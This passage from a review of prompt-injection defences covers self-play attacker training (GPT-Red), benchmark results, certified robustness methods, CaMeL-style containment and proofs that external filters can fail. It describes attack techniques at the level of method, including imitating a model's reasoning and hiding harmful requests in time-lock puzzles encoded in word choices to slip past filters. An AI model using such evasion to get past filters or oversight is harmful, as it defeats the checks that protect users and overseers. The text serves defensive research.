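Wallace and colleagues ran this check on a smaller model from the GPT-5 series. The defender had to follow a developer's instructions despite a lower-authority message meant to override them, an attack OpenAI calls direct prompt injection. Later attackers almost always did better than earlier ones against every saved defender, so the attackers at least were not cycling. During training, their success rate fell as the defender learned to resist one approach and rose as they moved to another. Simple attacks appeared early, and elaborate ones, such as imitating the defender's own reasoning, appeared only late, which also looks more like progress than repetition.

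In tests, the defenders' resistance to attacks not used in training rose fairly steadily. The researchers also trained defenders against two attackers that did not learn: a language model instructed to attack, and the same kind of model that could try out its attacks first. The defenders trained through self-play improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

The comparison probably makes self-play look somewhat better than it is. Of the six sets of attacks that OpenAI describes for this kind of test, four came entirely from attackers it had trained, and a fifth came partly from earlier self-play. Only one, from an online game called Tensor Trust, consisted of attacks by outsiders. Wallace and colleagues note that the machine-written sets are closer to what the defenders met in training. A defender that had learned only to resist the patterns typical of OpenAI's attackers would do well on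 most of the six sets.

### How GPT-5.6 did

OpenAI had trained its models on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors since GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.6, it generated attacks with GPT-Red itself and mixed them into the model's reinforcement learning. GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5. The results for GPT-5.6 therefore come from a model that had learned from GPT-Red's attacks, while GPT-Red had not had the same chance to learn from GPT-5.6.

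| Test of GPT-5.6 | Source of the attacks | Attacks adapted to GPT-5.6? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong saved attacks, new datasets and a new domain | GPT-Red, apparently throughout | No | Resisted from just over 50% to 89% |
| New attacks in scenarios from a public contest | GPT-Red | Yes | Under 4% succeeded |
| Original attacks from the same contest | People | No | Resisted all, after correcting one grading error |
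| Five sets of direct injections | GPT-Red and other OpenAI attackers | No | Large gains over GPT-5.1 |
| Tensor Trust | People | No | Better than GPT-5.1 |

The tests in the top row were meant to be hard. OpenAI ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also kept one dataset in each broad area, such as web search, out of training and left out agentic coding entirely. The tests therefore cover more than reworded versions of known attacks, since the tasks are new too. At the low end of the range, however, nearly half of the attacks still worked. Some of the shortfall may come from errors in the tests, which Wallace and colleagues say can keep any model from a perfect score.

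The figure of under 4% is the most impressive, because GPT-Red could try its attacks on GPT-5.6 and revise them. GPT-Red's success rate fell steadily from GPT-5.3 onwards. The test also left out the filters and other protections around the model, so an outsider should find the real product harder to attack. But the rate is an average over attempts. If every attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts in each scenario would succeed at least once in about 56% of scenarios. The true share could be much lower if the successes were all in a few weak scenarios.

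The human-written attacks give a more independent check. The grading program reported one success, but a person inspected it and found that the attack had not succeeded. However, these attacks are a fixed set written for older models, and nobody revised them for GPT-5.6. Some of the same people might do better if they could write new attacks against it.

Among direct injections, the largest reported gain was on attacks that imitate the model's reasoning. GPT-5.1 withstood 5.2% of them and GPT-5.6 withstood 95.9%. GPT-5.1 had received substantial robustness training, but not on attacks as strong as GPT-Red's. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show how much of the gain came from GPT-Red. The experiment on the smaller model is better evidence of GPT-Red's effect because the researchers varied only the attacker.

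OpenAI has since reported results for a later model, GPT-6 Sol. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), the model withstood 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, in which the attack is placed in material the model reads. About one indirect attack in 35 succeeded, compared with one direct attack in 10,000. These figures can't be compared with those for GPT-5.6 unless OpenAI used the same attacks in both tests. They do suggest that indirect injections, which matter most for agents, are still harder to train models to resist.

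### Google DeepMind's system and smaller studies

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind has been attacking successive versions of Gemini with adaptive methods. The company trains Gemini on a wide variety of attacks because a model trained only on hand-written ones may not resist others.

For Gemini 4, Google used the automated attacker mentioned earlier, which earns rewards for new techniques rather than new wordings. Successful attacks become training material, according to Damianakis and Psounis, who cite Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

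OpenAI sought the same variety by giving GPT-Red many different defenders, and relied on reading the attacks to check the result. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Google published neither its list of techniques nor any coverage figures. Outsiders therefore can't tell which company's attacker has the broader range.

They can attack the finished models. PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark built around office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, is the only known one with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in finding them. If the claim is right, other benchmarks missed vulnerabilities in the model.

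Academic studies of self-play use the same idea with less computing power and fewer kinds of task. Liu, Jiang and colleagues save resources by using one model for both roles, which makes a shared blind spot more likely. *DuoGuard* (2025) trains a separate filter instead of a chatbot, so its defender only has to classify text. Wallace and colleagues present their work mainly as a much larger version of such experiments, with more defenders and more realistic tasks. Success in a small experiment is therefore encouraging for the method, but it can't show whether a company's agents will resist attacks on their email.

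### Can robustness keep improving itself?

Wallace and colleagues hope they have started a "flywheel", in which each robust model helps train a better attacker, which helps make the next model more robust. The argument depends on four premises.

1. Stronger defenders train stronger attackers.
2. Those attackers find the failures that matter.
3. Learning to resist these failures also protects the model against other attacks.
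4. The model remains useful.

Therefore each round of training will leave the models more robust than the last.

There is good evidence that training against strong defenders produces strong attackers, at least up to a point. GPT-Red, which trained against OpenAI's most robust models, kept making progress on hard tasks where GPT-5.5 stalled. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained an attacker against increasingly robust models in three stages. When Damianakis and Psounis tested the attacker on Qwen3.6-35B, which it had not trained against, its first attempt worked in 42.6% of scenarios, compared with 10.4% for the benchmark's own attack.

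A very strong defender gives the attacker almost nothing to learn from. Suppose the attacker makes 12 attempts at each goal, as in the earlier example, and learns nothing when all of them fail. If each attempt has a 4% chance of success, about 39% of goals produce at least one success. At 0.1%, only 1.2% do. The same attacker from *Climbing the Hill* broke only five of 97 scenarios on the much more robust Claude Haiku 5.5. As real successes become rarer, a larger share of the apparent ones will be the judge's mistakes. Developers can add easier defenders to keep the attacker learning, but it may then learn mostly how to beat those. Improvement may therefore slow just as the defender becomes good, and developers could not tell from the training alone whether the remaining failures had gone or the attacker had stopped finding them.

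Two results support the premise that the attackers find failures that matter outside the laboratory. GPT-Red imitated a model's reasoning, a trick that other researchers discovered independently at about the same time, and it successfully attacked a working vending machine. However, OpenAI chose the goals, the places where GPT-Red could insert text and the rules for a valid attack. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on images, on attacks spread over several messages and on jailbreaks. A company can add these to the training once it has thought of them, but the premise is hardest to support for failures that nobody has thought of.

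The premise about other attacks has the most evidence both for and against it. GPT-5.6 resisted the human attacks and at least half of the attacks in each of the harder tests, including one in a domain left entirely out of its training. KataGo, however, repeatedly failed to withstand new attackers. GPT-5.6 faced a wider range of opponents, so it won't necessarily fail the same way, but OpenAI's results don't include the test that KataGo failed, in which a new attacker is trained against the finished defender.

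GPT-Red's double role makes this omission more serious, because an attacker that has helped to train a model no longer provides an independent test of it. Suppose GPT-Red would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones if none had been trained on its attacks. Its failure to break a model would then provide 3.17 bits of evidence that the model was acceptable. After training on its attacks, the models that are still unsafe will tend to be those with failures GPT-Red can't find. If it now breaks only 20% of unsafe models and 5% of acceptable ones, the same failure provides about 0.25 bits. Nobody has measured these rates, but it is clear enough that the training weakens the evidence. A positive control, meaning a model known to be breakable, would need the same training against GPT-Red as the model being tested. Without that training, the control would make GPT-Red seem better at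 distinguishing unsafe models from acceptable ones than it now is.

In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, the adaptive attacker had helped train the model, while the people who had not helped train it supplied only fixed attacks. FAR.AI, which found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, was independent but also used fixed attacks. These tests lacked an attacker that was both independent and adaptive, such as a group of people or a model from another company that trains against GPT-5.6 without using GPT-Red's attacks.

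There is less evidence about how this training affects usefulness. OpenAI rewarded its defenders for finishing their tasks, which should discourage them from resisting attacks by refusing to work. Wallace and colleagues say they also tested whether GPT-5.6 refuses too much, but they don't report the results. Other kinds of defence can make agents much less useful. In tests by Damianakis and Psounis, three systems that restrict an agent's actions from outside reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by 18 to 32 percentage points. Training doesn't necessarily reduce usefulness as much, but a chatbot that has learned to distrust every review it reads would summarise reviews poorly.

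Even if all four premises hold in one round, they may not hold in the next, because the models also change between rounds. If a round of training removes half of a model's failures while its new tools and abilities double them, users are no safer than before. Wallace and colleagues call robustness "far from solved" and hope only that the method will keep pace with more capable models and attackers. A developer could test that hope by training a new attacker from scratch against each release and recording how much computing it took to reach, say, a 50% success rate. An increase from one release to the next would be better evidence of a flywheel than any score from the attacker used in training.

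## Proving robustness from finite samples

If a developer trains ten new attackers against a release and they all fail, an eleventh could still succeed. To rule that out, the developer needs a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no input in a stated set causes a failure. Random tests don't normally provide one, because they only put an upper bound on how often the system fails on inputs like those tested. They can provide one if the developer builds the system so that its behaviour on random inputs limits its behaviour on the worst ones.

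### Randomised smoothing

Suppose the publisher has a neural network that sorts book covers by genre, and someone wants to pass off a crime novel as a romance by altering its cover slightly. Randomised smoothing turns any such network into a classifier with a guarantee. Other researchers had already proposed the method when Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how much it guarantees. It has three steps:

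1. Make many copies of the cover and add random noise to every pixel of each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Have the network label each noisy copy.
3. Answer with the most common label.

Let p be the chance that the network gives a noisy copy the winning label. If p is more than one half, the majority answer stays the same for every altered cover closer to the original than

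R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

A normally distributed quantity has probability p of being less than Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its average. For p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28, so if σ is 0.5, the radius R is 0.64. The distance between two covers is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in their pixel values, which are on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker limited to a distance of 0.64 could change one value by 163 of the usual 255 brightness steps, or 1,000 values by about five steps each.

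The method works because the noise is much larger than the alteration, so noisy copies of the altered cover closely resemble noisy copies of the original. Cohen and colleagues worked out which network would lose the most votes when an attacker moves the cover a distance d. Even with that network, the winning label keeps at least a share

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

of the votes, where Φ(z) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity is less than z standard deviations above its average. In the example, the label keeps at least 75% at a distance of 0.3, 61% at 0.5 and half at 0.64. For any larger change, there is some network with the same p whose answer would flip, so nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone.

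Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label, then 100,000 new ones to find a lower bound on p with 99.9% confidence. To establish that p is at least 0.9, about 90,300 of the 100,000 copies must get the guessed label. If the lower bound is one half or less, the procedure gives no certificate. If all 100,000 copies get that label, the bound is 0.001^(1/100,000), by the same reasoning as for a test in which no attack succeeds. This gives a radius of 3.8σ, the largest that 100,000 copies can certify.

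These samples measure how often the network outputs each class when the publisher adds noise to the input. The theorem extends the result to every attack within the radius, so the samples don't need to resemble attacks.

### What the guarantee covers

The procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius within which the majority answer could in fact change. It doesn't show that the answer is right, so Cohen and colleagues also counted how often the classifier was both correct and certified on 500 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection:

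| Radius | Correct and certified | Correct without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Each row uses the noise level that worked best for that radius. More noise makes larger radii possible but makes the photographs harder to recognise. For new photographs, the percentages are average-case estimates, because each new photograph needs its own certificate. Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds on a graphics card, while classifying one with 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds.

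The guarantee applies to an ideal vote among unlimited copies. A classifier that uses 100 copies may occasionally give a different answer, and an attacker can sometimes make the vote so close that the classifier gives no answer. The guarantee also does not cover changes that are large by this measure, such as the boxing pirate's cropping.

### An estimate that looks like a certificate

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced a score called CLEVER, which also uses random samples near an image to calculate a distance. Suppose a network scores "crime" six points above "romance" for a cover, and this lead never shrinks by more than three points per unit of distance. An attacker must then move the cover at least two units to change the answer. CLEVER measures the lead's slope at many random points, records the steepest in each batch, and uses extreme value theory to estimate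 the steepest slope anywhere nearby. The score is the lead divided by that estimate, up to a set maximum.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample rounds each pixel value before it enters the network. The network works almost as before and is about as easy to fool, but its output now stays flat between sudden jumps. Random points almost always land on the flat parts, where the slope is zero, so CLEVER gives the network a high robustness score.

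CLEVER's theory excludes functions with jumps, but Goodfellow could replace each jump with a steep ramp, which the theory allows. If the ramps are narrow enough, the samples will almost certainly miss them, with no warning to the user. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) responds that CLEVER samples so many points that it is likely to escape regions where the slope is hidden, though it accepts that rounding needs separate treatment. Being likely to escape these regions is useful for an estimate but does not guarantee robustness.

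Smoothing depends on an average, which random samples can bound for any network, but CLEVER depends on a maximum, which samples can miss because the steepest point may always lie between them. Similarly, a planted trigger can lie outside any number of random probes.

### Why distance means little in text

Smoothing doesn't carry over directly to language, because normally distributed noise can't be added to a word. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead hide random tokens and measure distance by the number of tokens the attacker changes.

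The number of words changed is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Replacing one word turns the harmless question "Who dies in chapter one?" into "Who kills in chapter one?", which asks for a spoiler. Translating the second question into Welsh changes every word but leaves the request the same.

An attacker also has little reason to keep the changes small. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) points out that people trying to get past a chatbot's safeguards don't need to hide the text they add, which may be longer than the request itself. A large radius may not even be desirable, because a good filter should change its answer when added text makes a harmful request harmless. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) observes that 20 extra tokens can do this, for example by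 asking the model to refuse and explain the danger.

### Certificates for language models

Erase-and-check, a method from Kumar and colleagues, handles added text without using noise. It deletes tokens from the end of a message one at a time, up to a limit d, and runs a filter on the full message and every shortened version. If the filter flags any of them, the system blocks the message. Suppose the filter flags "Who is the murderer?" and an attacker adds up to d tokens to the end. One of the versions checked is the original question, so the system must block the message whatever the added tokens are.

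With Llama 2 as the filter, the method certifiably detected 92% of harmful requests with up to 20 tokens added, and correctly passed 97% of harmless ones. The 92% is the filter's accuracy on the harmful requests before any tokens are added, so the certificate doesn't help with a request the filter misses without them, such as one in Welsh.

The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add text. If the attacker may add 20 tokens at the end, the filter runs 21 times. If the 20 tokens could be anywhere in a 100-token message, it would have to check more than 10²⁰ versions.

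Hiding tokens at random can protect against changed words as well as added ones, but only a few. Suppose a filter classifies a message from a random ten of its 100 tokens, and the system takes a majority vote over many such samples. If the attacker changes six tokens, 52% of the samples will contain none of them, so the attacker can't overturn a vote to block the original message if it was unanimous. If the attacker changes seven, only 47% of the samples are unaffected and the guarantee no longer holds. The filter also has to classify each sample using only a tenth of the message.

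Chen and colleagues replaced tokens at random instead of hiding them. On AdvBench requests, they certified a filter based on GPT-4o against an average of 2.02 changed tokens. For a Llama-3-8B filter, the average was 6.41, assuming the attacker could change only a stretch of text at the end.

A more basic problem with Cheng and colleagues' certificate is that it requires too small a voting margin. Let P be the share of samples that contain none of the attacker's tokens. Their paper certifies a message when the winning answer's share of the votes exceeds the other answer's by more than 1 − 2P. Suppose P is one half, and 60% of samples lead to a refusal while 40% don't. The margin of 20 points passes because 1 − 2P is zero. But the attacker's tokens appear in half of the samples and could flip every refusal there, leaving as few as 10% refusing. The margin would have to exceed 2 − 2P to rule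 this out. The paper also reports that the defence cut the success rate of a known kind of attack from 84.2% to 1.2%. That result doesn't depend on the formula, but it doesn't guarantee robustness.

Other guarantees depend on assumptions about the attack. SmoothLLM, described in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the replies. Its certificate assumes that a jailbreak always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds, because success rates fall gradually, and proposes a weaker assumption based on data from known attacks.

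Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, give a general condition for defences of this type. If each of N altered copies draws a refusal with probability r, the majority refuses with probability at least 1 − ε when

r ≥ ½ + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N).

With 100 copies, r, the refusal rate per copy, must be at least 62% for the majority to refuse 95% of the time. But r depends on the jailbreak. If a new one draws refusals from only 20% of copies, the majority will almost never refuse, and voting makes the defence worse. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) warns that these certificates guarantee nothing against jailbreaks that work through their meaning.

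Robustness is harder still to prove for conversations. If a model stays safe with at least 95% probability at each turn, whatever the attacker does, multiplying these probabilities guarantees only about 60% after ten turns. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) improves on this by grouping similar conversations, since a model may be more reliably safe while a conversation stays within a group than when it moves between groups. The paper reports that GPT-4o stays safe with at least 55% probability over five turns and 32% over ten, against an attacker who can change about five characters per message. Computing the bounds takes about two and a half hours on one high-end graphics processor, or a comparable amount of paid access to a model.

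The theorem requires probabilities that hold for every safe conversation and every permitted attacker, but Liu and colleagues estimated them from 100 samples per group. Goodfellow's objection to CLEVER also applies here.

A certificate may also cover only the average case. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) describes a way to choose a filter's instructions with a statistical guarantee on the share of attacks it misses. With the limit set at 10%, the filter missed no more than 7% even when the attacker had 100 tries at each example. But the guarantee doesn't cover repeated tries, so the 7% is only a test result.

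### Limiting what a deceived model can do

Most of these certificates are possible because they cover a small set of inputs. Developers can instead allow any input and guarantee only that certain failures won't follow. This approach is attractive because, according to Damianakis and Psounis, a growing number of people think that developers can contain prompt injection but are unlikely ever to eliminate it.

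CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is the best-known example. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Suppose an editor asks an agent to find a reviewer's address in a letter and send the reviewer a manuscript. One model sees the editor's request but not the letter, and writes the plan as a short program. A second model reads the letter and extracts the address, but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels every piece of data with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the publisher's rules.

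A sentence hidden in the letter can't add a step to the plan, whatever its language or wording, because the model that writes the plan never reads the letter. The hidden sentence can still make the second model return a rival's address, so the publisher needs a rule against sending manuscripts to addresses that come from untrusted text. The interpreter will then block the call even though the second model has been fooled.

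The protection depends on the rules. If no rule covers the rival's address, the manuscript is sent. If the editor only wants a summary of some reviews, a planted sentence can make the summary false without causing a forbidden action. CaMeL is also designed for a trusted user, so it doesn't stop a fan from jailbreaking the detective-novel chatbot.

Nikolaou and colleagues add that CaMeL checks each tool call separately, so it has no natural way to require, for example, that an agent eventually close every ticket it opens. Their extension checks the whole plan before it runs. The interpreter may also be a weak point. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that the plans are written in Python, and that some features of the language prevent strong guarantees about where information flows.

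Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed CaMeL after two and a half years of what he considered alarmingly little progress. With its guarantees in place, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended system, according to *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025). According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), this gap should shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Some loss of flexibility is deliberate, though. Willison also quotes the researchers behind a set of similar designs, who say that these designs explicitly prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

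### What filters cannot guarantee

Putting a filter in front of the model may not be enough for the publisher to avoid such restrictions. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that no filter of a certain kind can work for every model. Its main theorem uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a long time to solve, even with many computers. An attacker hides a harmful request inside a puzzle that the model has time to solve but a much faster filter does not.

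An attacker can hide the puzzle in a message that reads like any other. A program that writes ordinary messages makes many random choices between words, and the attacker can let the puzzle determine those choices. The model can then work backwards from the words to the puzzle. A filter that could tell such messages from innocent ones could also break the puzzle early.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

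- Time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.
- The filter runs much faster than the model and can't see inside it.
- Innocent messages vary enough to hide a puzzle.
- The model is one that solves the puzzle and follows the hidden request.

Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. In two further theorems, they prove that even much slower filters fail when the model cooperates with the attacker through a secret or public key.

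They also prove a limit on filters that read a model's replies. For any model, there is a second model whose replies are all harmful by some standard, yet no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's replies. This matters only when harm is hard to recognise, unlike cases where the filter only has to check for a murderer's name.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, but their theorems support only the narrower claim that nobody can guarantee such a filter will work without knowing something about the model. A particular filter may still work well on a particular model, and the main theorem doesn't cover Anthropic's newer detector, which reads its model's internal activity. Ball and colleagues reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed contrived until someone exploited them, and cite a theft of more than $60 million from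 Ethereum contracts in 2016. This history is a good reason not to rely on a filter alone when the model's training is in doubt, but it doesn't show that an honestly trained model has such a weakness.

### Do only proofs count?

An attack may fail only because it is too weak, so Cohen and colleagues prefer proofs. Chen and colleagues found a likely example of this in language models. Their strongest attack reduced the measured robustness of four deterministic defences to between 0% and 2%, but left three randomised ones at 62% to 88%. They doubt that the randomised defences are that robust, because randomness can hide failures from an attack, as it did in some of the image defences.

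Proofs don't cover most of what real attackers do. Suppose the publisher can choose between a filter certified against two changed tokens and an uncertified one that has withstood attacks from hundreds of skilled people who could try anything. If it accepted only proofs, it would have to choose the first, even though the certificate doesn't cover a fan who rewrites the whole question. The second would probably protect better against the publisher's actual visitors.

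A proof is more useful when it covers the failures the owner most needs to prevent. If an agent can pay invoices, a guarantee that no text in an email can change the payee is valuable, even if the same email can still corrupt a summary. Testers can then spend less time attacking what the proof covers and more time looking for faults in the interpreter, tool calls that no rule covers, and false information that does harm without breaking a rule.
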